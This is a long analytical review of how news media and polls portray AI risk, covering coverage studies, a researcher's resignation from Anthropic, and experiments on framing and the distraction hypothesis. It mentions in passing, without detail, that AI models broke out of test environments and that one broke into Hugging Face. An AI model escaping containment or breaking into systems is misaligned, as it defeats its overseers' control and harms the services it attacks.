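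The categories also affect the results. Piper and Pearman's list of cautionary keywords includes "trust" and "security", so a positive story about AI keeping bank accounts secure could count as a warning. Zhou and colleagues checked their model's risk labels against human judgments on 100 items and found that roughly 28% of the risks it labeled weren't there, and that it missed about 21% of the risks that were present. Errors of that size are too small to explain the gap between news and TikTok, but they make the difference between 3.3% and 6.2% rather doubtful.

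Automated studies can also analyze only the articles that researchers can obtain. Allaham and colleagues could download just 17.5% of the articles they had identified, because of paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links. The four North American newspapers that Piper and Pearman studied all charge their readers. The two studies therefore describe largely different parts of the American press, and both stop in 2024, before most of the capabilities that now worry people existed.

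None of the three studies checked whether the articles were right. A program can count how often reporters mention a danger, but judging whether they mention it too often requires an independent measure of the danger.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in posts on X. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes them at length. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He predicted systems that could "hack anything" and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But he was optimistic that the companies could coordinate, and he suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary.

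Headline writers used Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) and The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Indian agency story that reprinted nearly all of the posts. The quotation in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had publicly agreed with Coxon.

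The Associated Press sent its story to newsrooms across the United States. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quoted no outside expert, and neither Coxon nor the companies had answered her messages. She mentioned that models from both companies had broken out of test environments that summer, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares. She toned down Coxon's main claim, writing that "some" people working on AI held this belief, but left out his optimism and his proposed ban. She also wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, although X counts views, and one person can account for several.

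### Which claims reporters examined

Reporters learned most by asking Coxon questions. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his shares vested, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. He also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. This is much milder than "Neither company is acting responsibly", and people who read only his posts wouldn't have known he held this milder view.

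Others looked into Coxon's connections. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reported that in 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a major donor to work on AI risk and an investor in Anthropic. It added that three well-known advocates of AI regulation shared his post within 15 minutes, but conceded that none of this necessarily disproved what he said. Coxon said on Fox News that he hadn't worked with any third parties on going public. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he decided on his own to leave, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his posts.

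Coxon's best-known claim combines a statement about what AI developers believe with a prediction about AI. The statement about developers was easy to check, and several of his former colleagues confirmed it. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

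Some details got lost as the story spread. Hubinger's estimate covered the decade to 2036, whereas Coxon had written of the end of this decade, and the headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, used the earlier date. According to Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI*, Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, gave a timeline closer to Coxon's, saying AI developers believe extinction could come within a few years. The same Czech article repeats a caution from The Next Web that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, and that many researchers put the risk much lower or at zero. Hubinger had also written that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet.

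The prediction was harder to examine because Coxon gave reporters few details. Forlini complained that Coxon named no dangerous project and shared no emails or screenshots. The journalist Taylor Lorenz called this "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had revealed no wrongdoing by either company. Coxon agrees that he isn't a whistleblower and says he was only repeating in public what researchers say in private.

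Forlini's demand for documents is reasonable for Coxon's accusation that the companies are acting irresponsibly, which concerns things they have already done. It makes less sense for the prediction, because no leaked email could show what a future AI will do. Test results and incidents like the summer's escapes are better evidence, and reporters could have asked experts on both sides how much they prove.

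### Why this warning spread

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. In the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains that "fear sells". Fear alone can't explain the hundredfold difference between Sharma's post and Coxon's, because Sharma had also given a frightening warning, that "the world is in peril".

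Lambert and Lichtenberg both think the public had changed. Polls showed most Americans turning against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September a large majority opposed having one nearby, and an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. Lichtenberg also mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems increasingly plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen as easily with true claims as with false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against what he said.

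The attention soon led to new records. Coxon had a Wikipedia article within a day, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. It added an entry titled *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), although the event was a resignation and no AI system had done anything new. Anyone who counted the monitor's entries to find out whether AI was becoming more dangerous would partly be measuring news coverage.

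### Whether the coverage was credulous

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) accuses the press of telling the public, with no evidence, that software had become conscious and was about to kill everyone. He thinks this coverage helped AI companies exaggerate their products and drew attention away from pollution, lost jobs and corruption.

Bode is right that the first stories contained little evidence. But the posts newspapers quoted contain nothing about consciousness, and they are about systems Coxon expected soon, not today's software. Bode also wrote that no company was really slowing down, but Anthropic has since delayed its next big training run. He gives no count to show that stories about extinction displaced stories about other harms. They may have, since a newsroom has only so many reporters, but public anger about data centres was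 at a peak in the same month.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, makes a more careful version of the complaint, which he links to criti-hype. He accepts that there is a serious risk of rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure, but objects that journalists repeated figures such as 10% or 20% and rarely asked where they came from. This criticism is fair, since Hubinger's 10% is a judgment, not calculated from data. A reporter could have asked what sequence of events he had in mind and what would make him lower the number. Jones goes too far when he says there is no evidence of AI improving itself. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is some evidence, although people still run that research.

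Defenders of the coverage can point out that when people who build a technology think it might kill everyone, the public has an interest in knowing that, even if they are wrong. Coxon was also not alone in his concern. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

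On balance, the press was right to run the story but told readers too little about the disagreement. A good first-day report could have said in two sentences that many researchers share the fear, that many others think the risk is tiny, and that nobody has a reliable way to calculate it. A Fox News column, which the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva republished in Spanish as *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, makes the related point that reporters have little idea how serious the threat is when the industry can't agree. That is a reason to report the range of opinion, which journalists can do without settling the question.

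### Whether coverage overstates AI

A story can overstate what AI does well and understate its dangers, or the reverse. A warning that AI will soon hack anything is cautionary, but it also makes AI sound extremely powerful. North American newspapers are more cautious in tone than papers elsewhere, but that doesn't show which papers overrate or underrate the technology.

Regional differences in coverage don't show which outlets have the balance right. South African outlets may write more about economic harm because the country is very unequal and AI could do more of that harm there. Probably no single amount of coverage is right for every country.

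One social media video, as paraphrased by Zhou and colleagues, describes chatbots as doctors "you can always trust", which overstates the reliability of any AI system. News articles about health were much more likely to mention mistakes. But even in North America, the stories Piper and Pearman studied were fairly positive about AI in healthcare and most negative about AI in politics, so a single newspaper's tone can vary with the use of AI it covers.

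Coverage of a single release can also overstate some of a model's abilities and understate others. The headlines about Anthropic's November model left out its failures of judgment and its work on gene therapy, so readers could expect too much of it as a research assistant and too little in biology. The headlines about its hacking ability were about right, since tests and outside engineers supported them.

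A researcher could check news coverage of AI hacking by comparing a month's stories with that month's test results. No such test exists for whether AI will cause human extinction, so a reporter can at most establish who expects it, who doesn't, and what each side would accept as evidence that it was wrong.

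## Experiments on how named dangers change perceived risk

Karl Bode complained that stories about extinction drew attention away from pollution and lost jobs, repeating a claim that critics of AI had made since at least 2023. The claim, which researchers call the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of a future catastrophe makes people care less about the harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. At first, people mostly asserted or denied it without data, but researchers have since tested part of it with experiments. They have also used similar methods to study which other features of a description of AI affect readers.

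### The distraction hypothesis

The June 2023 *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" called warnings of an AI doomsday a magician's sleight of hand. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but their managers overruled them, and seven people died. Setting aside the risk of extinction therefore requires very strong evidence that it won't happen, which Price thought *Nature*'s editors couldn't have had.

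Price shows that a small chance of extinction can deserve attention. But people could still neglect biased software when discussion focuses on extinction. He thought one community should handle both kinds of risk, which is sensible advice but isn't evidence that people follow it.

The hypothesis could be true of institutions but not of individuals. A foundation might move its grants from AI bias to extinction risk, for example, while the public worries about bias as much as ever. The effect on individuals is much easier to test, because a researcher can give people different things to read and ask what they think.

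### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. All three were preregistered, meaning that Hoes and Gilardi published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data, which makes it harder to search the results for a favorable finding.

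Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read nothing. The headlines came from real stories, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

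Participants then rated a range of possible outcomes. In Study 1, they rated AI's capability by judging how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, a wording that mixes up what AI could do with what it will do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this. In Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened, and in Study 3 they used all three questions. Separating likelihood from impact matters because someone can believe that an AI takeover would be terrible but will never happen.

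The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
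| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign of a real effect, but Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would probably have fallen below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted P values correct for the number of hypotheses.

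The headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, at least on the five-point scale. Six of the seven results for immediate harm were also positive, whereas they should have been negative if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Reading that AI could destroy humanity may make people think of it as powerful, and so as more capable of smaller kinds of damage too.

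The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 is too close to the usual threshold to justify ignoring the result. But there was a small rise in Study 3, which used the same question. The rise and its unadjusted P value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in Study 2. A smaller fall is still possible. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 on the ten-point scale.

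Participants rated existential outcomes as less likely than immediate harms but gave the two roughly equal ratings for impact. This is odd, because a catastrophe for all of humanity should score higher than biased software. Perhaps participants gave lower impact ratings to outcomes they didn't believe in, although the question told them to suppose that each outcome had occurred. If so, the only sign of distraction comes from the impact question, which participants seem to have understood least well.

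After reading about threats to humanity's existence, participants were still most concerned about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi are therefore right that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about immediate harms.

However, rating scales don't force participants to choose between dangers. Someone can give every danger a nine, even though they have only one vote and limited time to read the news. Asking people to divide a fixed budget between dangers would better test whether one danger distracts them from others.

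The participants also answered in a single sitting, right after reading, while real readers see similar warnings for months. Repetition could strengthen or weaken an effect. It made little difference in the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot, but that experiment was about economic policy. Hoes and Gilardi collected their data two years before AI models began breaking out of test environments, so readers may now find the same headlines more believable.

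### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

Naming one AI danger might distract institutions from others even if it doesn't distract individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks from treating AI as human, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The experiments count against a simple version of the hypothesis that individuals are distracted, but they don't show what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention. The overview contrasts them with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

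Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, made the most careful attempt to check the institutional version. They found four claims in the popular arguments: that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer the conversation towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. For each claimed effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

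Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would have excited investors and frightened other people at the same time. Executives were prominent in policy debates long before anyone asked them about extinction. Those in other industries, such as tobacco, usually played risks down. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

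Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, has an interest in that conclusion because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Most of their points are still reasonable, but the one about Newsom is out of date because California now has a law on severe risks from advanced AI. Neither that law nor Newsom's earlier veto proves whether the state was neglecting other harms or protecting people from them.

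Data on searches and grants from 2023 provide some evidence on whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. Interest in researchers and organisations that work on present harms mostly held steady or grew after the extinction warnings that spring, although searches about copyright may have fallen. In August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, more than twice its grant of 2021. The British government's international summit in November fits the distraction hypothesis better, since three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential danger. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with the other harms.

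Growing totals can't settle whether talk of extinction reduces coverage of AI's present harms, because interest in all AI topics grew in 2023. Suppose a newspaper published 100 stories about AI one year, 50 of them about present harms, and 300 the next year, 100 of them about present harms. Its coverage of those harms has doubled, but their share has fallen from a half to a third. Each side can cite one of these figures, but neither shows what the newspaper would have published if nobody had mentioned extinction.

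The best evidence on newsrooms comes from articles that Allaham and colleagues collected in six countries. The articles span the 2023 surge in extinction warnings but emphasised economic and environmental harm most, so present harms didn't vanish from the news. To find out whether extinction stories displaced any coverage of present harms, a researcher could count stories about bias or job losses in the weeks before and after a sudden event such as Jacob Coxon's resignation, when those harms themselves hadn't changed.

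The evidence so far suggests that warnings about existential risk did not drive present harms off the agenda, at least in 2023 and 2024. But those harms might have received more attention without the warnings.

### Human-sounding words

Hoes and Gilardi gave people different information about AI. A writer can also describe the same facts in different words, and critics such as Bender and Inie think words that make AI sound human mislead readers even when the facts are right.

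For an experiment run between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues edited three published articles about language models and three about recommendation systems (programs that suggest products or videos). They made two versions of each set, changing the wording but not the substance. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems were "smart engines" in one version and "complex sets of algorithms" in the other.

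Each participant read one packet of seven or eight pages and answered questions about AI before and after. The questions covered who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people. They then compared how much opinions changed among readers of the human-sounding packets and readers of the others.

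They expected that there might be no difference, and an ordinary P value is bad at showing that. A large P value can mean that the words have no effect or that the study had too few participants to detect one. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₁₀ = P(data | there is an effect) / P(data | there is no effect)

A Bayes factor of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if there is an effect as if there isn't. A factor of 1/5 means the reverse, and researchers often invert it and write BF₀₁ = 5. Multiplying a reader's odds of an effect before the study by the Bayes factor gives the odds they should hold afterwards. For example, a reader who thought an effect was as likely as not and then sees a factor of 5 against it should put the chance of no effect at five in six, or about 83%. By a common convention, a factor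 of less than 3 in either direction is only weak evidence.

The result also depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. A tiny difference between groups is strong evidence against a theory that predicts a huge effect, but weak evidence for or against one that predicts a tiny effect. Hou and colleagues repeated their calculations with expected effects 0.5 and 1.5 times the original size and reached mostly the same conclusions.

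There were 13 measures of opinion. With both technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured no effect of human-sounding words on 12 of them and were inconclusive on the other, which was whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, they favoured no effect on seven and were inconclusive on five. The measure about teachers gave weak evidence of an effect, but one weak result out of 13 is about what chance would produce.

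The critics' main worry about vocabulary has little support, at least in a single sitting with adults who have probably read about AI many times. Someone who has heard for years that computers "think" may no longer notice the word. The participants were also all Americans whose main language was English.

### The packet about catastrophe

To check whether half an hour of reading can change people's views of AI, Hou and colleagues gave another group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. The 97 people in this group then had a more negative view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). The evidence favoured little or no change in whom they blamed for harm or in whether they expected AI to replace human workers.

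The experiment was inconclusive about whether the packet increased fear of loss of control. This is surprising because loss of control is the fear people most often associate with AI catastrophe. With only 97 readers, the experiment may have been too small to show a moderate change.

These results come from comparing one group with itself before and after reading, and participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The result on safety testing is also less reliable than the one on society. Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society both times, but they changed the questions about safety testing to avoid repeating themselves. If the later questions invited gloomier answers, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. The data are public, so anyone could remove most of this uncertainty by subtracting the changes among people who read the neutral packets.

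### One sentence or a whole article

Before ChatGPT, the evidence suggested that descriptions of AI hardly mattered. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. One group read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" sentence). A second read that AI "will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" sentence). A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

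On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. The difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was larger than chance would easily explain, but neither group clearly differed from the people who had read nothing.

Bingaman and colleagues also showed people pictures of Siri and Alexa, friendly robots, or film villains such as the Terminator. The pictures had no clear effect on their own. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful sentence, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the villains with the frightening one. These were the extremes of 16 groups of about 120 people each, and the highest and lowest of 16 such groups would differ by about 0.3 on average even if no sentence or picture had any effect. The extremes fell where one would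 expect, so the combination probably has some effect, but a smaller one than the observed gap of 0.48.

A survey experiment in May 2024 divided about 3,000 Americans into three groups. One read a 426-word mock news article on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education, another read a 405-word article on how AI would harm the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Participants then rated AI's future impact on these areas, and on quality of life, from 1 to 7. The hopeful article raised the average rating by 0.40, and the alarming one lowered it by 0.80. The alarming article also reduced trust in science and increased support for federal regulation and for the view that scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI, while the hopeful article changed none of these three attitudes.

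Some of this is unsurprising, since someone who has just read that AI will damage schools is likely to say so when asked about schools a minute later. The people in the article groups may also have been more attentive than the control group, because the survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. It ended with 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out equal in size, more than a third of the people who received an article are missing from the results.

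The experiments suggest that people's views shift more when they read more material. The frightening sentence from 2020 lowered support by about 2% of the scale's length, Hoes and Gilardi's five headlines raised AI's perceived capability for existential harm by about 7%, and the alarming article lowered ratings of AI's impact by about 13%. These figures are only a rough guide because the experiments used different questions in different years. None of the experiments followed up weeks later, so any of the changes could have faded within a day.

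The alarming article had twice the effect of the hopeful one. This may be because bad news is more persuasive, or because participants had already heard plenty of good news about AI from companies that sell it.

### Naming a particular ability or failing

Most of these experiments compare hope with fear, or one kind of danger with another. The most direct test of whether it matters what people name would be to change only one stated capability or limitation. Very few experiments do this, though a few others come close.

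In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) made three videos of under five minutes with the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. The videos presented language models as machines, explaining how they produce text; as tools, explaining what they are useful for; or as possible companions. In November 2024, 470 Americans watched one of the videos or none, then rated how far they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

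People who had watched the companion video rated the models' capacities at an average of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, against 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned. Viewers had apparently inferred other abilities from the few they heard about. But they were no more likely than anyone else to credit the models with bodily capacities such as feeling tired.

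This result is compatible with Hou and colleagues' finding that human-sounding words had little effect, because they changed only the words, while the companion video made a different claim about what language models are. Together, the two experiments suggest that people respond more to what a text or video claims than to its vocabulary.

Thinking more highly of a machine's mind also doesn't mean trusting what it writes more. Participants trusted the models' output most after the tool video (4.77) and least after the companion video (4.31). In a second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. Explaining how the system works may therefore do more to keep people alert than warning them that it isn't human.

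Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, varied which of a chatbot's strengths a news article named. In Germany, 862 people read about a study in which the chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version of the article praised the chatbot's empathy and warmth, another its precision and objectivity, and a third mentioned neither. Each version was written in two forms, one emphasising progress and the other risk.

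The researchers report that emphasising progress raised trust by 0.43 on a seven-point scale and that mentioning precision raised it by 0.48, but these effects can't simply be added together. When the other published coefficients are included, trust was lowest for the risk article that mentioned neither set of strengths, and between 0.28 and 0.48 higher for each of the other five articles. Praising the chatbot's precision or its warmth seems to have been enough to offset general misgivings, since trust was then almost the same whether the rest of the article was about progress or risk.

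The clearest experiment on limitations concerns medical advice. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond “AI Can Make Mistakes”*, showed 116 Americans the short disclaimer that most chatbots carry. Another 384 also read a series of cards that each named a risk, explained it, and gave an example of a bad answer to a health question. Some read about general risks of language models and others about risks specific to health. Half the versions also explained why the problems occur, for instance because a model generates text from probabilities.

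People who read the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 among those who saw only the disclaimer, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The cards about health lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining the causes added no clear effect (P = 0.071), so this result doesn't show that teaching people how language models work makes them more careful.

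The cards made people less willing to use a chatbot instead of a search engine for medical questions or for help with an impairment. But they still preferred a chatbot for emotional companionship, so a warning about wrong answers may have little effect on someone who wants company. People who read the cards also felt no surer about when to rely on AI. They rated their confidence at 3.85, compared with 3.97 in the disclaimer group, a difference too small to mean much. People who already understood AI well did become more confident, which suggests that a list of failings is most useful to people who already know how to apply it.

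Participants had to rate how important each limitation on the cards was and say whether they had known about it, so the experiment didn't test the effect of naming limitations alone. It also can't show that the lower level of trust was the right one, because nobody checked whether readers of the cards became better at spotting bad advice. Patients may also come to harm if they ignore good advice.

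Warnings may also affect how easily AI persuades people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants saw a general warning before talking with a model that tried to change their views, and others saw none. It found that the warning helped protect participants against persuasion.

### When a capability arrives

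Claims about future capabilities usually come with a date, and people who want governments to act often assume that an earlier date will cause more alarm. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that, according to experts, transformative AI could replace workers in many kinds of jobs, from software engineers to nurses. The date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group read no forecast.

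According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), AI forecasts with earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs. They also didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that read forecasts, they found that reading any forecast raised concern somewhat but didn't change which policies people wanted.

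UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount on its own, and suggests that people found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. That may be right, but a significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 don't prove that the two forecasts had different effects. The safer conclusion is that moving the date by 34 years made little difference.

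This result suggests that advocates may not win support for a policy by announcing that powerful AI is close. But in March 2024 many people could dismiss a forecast for 2026 as a sales pitch. The same forecast might be more persuasive now that AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories.

### Seeing what AI can do

Learning about a capability by using it may affect people differently from reading about it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave 1,041 working-age people in Britain three office tasks in July 2023: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged about half the participants to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to use it.

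Participants who saw what ChatGPT could do were no more afraid for their jobs than other participants, although Haslberger and colleagues had predicted they would be. They were also more likely to think AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit its use. Yet they expressed more support for progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these participants expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about people who wouldn't.

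The German researchers found something similar in a second experiment, with 868 people. Participants first read an article about AI and labour shortages that emphasised either progress or risk, then talked to a chatbot about another subject. Which article they read did not directly affect how much they trusted the chatbot, although the risk article had a very small indirect effect by making people more afraid.

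Both experiments gave people a pleasant but limited experience of AI. The ChatGPT of July 2023 could polish an email but couldn't do a day's work unsupervised. Everyone in the British sample also already had an account. An office worker who watches a 2026 agent finish a day's tasks in a morning might well find that more alarming than any headline.

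## Which dangers the public names and which messages win support

In an experiment, the researcher chooses which danger people read about. Pollsters make a similar choice when they write questions, so the worries they report depend partly on what they asked. Campaigners study the same worries in the hope of turning them into support for regulation, and some have tested which messages do that best.

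### Open questions and fixed lists

Few people bring up AI unless asked. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. Without prompting, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

When pollsters ask about AI, more Americans are worried than hopeful, but the figures depend on the answers offered. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly recruited Americans and found more negative than positive answers in all five. Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Ipsos offered no middle answer, and 57% said AI was bad for society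 and 42% said it was good.

Roser left out polls whose respondents had signed themselves up, because such polls can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked a random sample the same question and got 3%.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and work in two ways. When asked for a numerical forecast, 66% predicted that AI would reduce jobs. When asked to describe in their own words how automation and AI were affecting the number, quality and pay of jobs, 37% gave a pessimistic answer, and 30% didn't know or gave an answer that couldn't be classified. The open question was broader, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but many of the 66% probably had no firm opinion before the survey asked for one.

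A poll that gives people a fixed list of dangers can only show how they rank the dangers on that list. In April 2026, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation, the two highest shares. Human extinction wasn't on the list. Ipsos included it in an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the share of Americans who saw a high risk of each danger: 73% for AI hacking secure systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% for greater inequality and 33% for extinction.

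Extinction was bound to rank below job losses on such a list, because it would also eliminate everyone's jobs and so can't be the likelier of the two. Its last place shows that people think it less likely than the other dangers, but they don't necessarily care about it least.

The order changes when pollsters ask what the government should do. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation, though respondents could rate every goal as important.

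When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a separate September survey.

### You and society

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 Americans in October 2025 to rate how risky AI would be. They found that 48.6% chose one of the two highest ratings for society, 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves.

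The first drop makes sense, because AI could damage elections or the courts without putting most individuals in much danger. The second is harder to justify, because if the sample represents the country, its members' own risks should on average match those of the average American. This drop may reflect the common belief that misfortunes happen mainly to others. Expected benefits showed almost no such pattern, at 25.5%, 22.7% and 25.3%.

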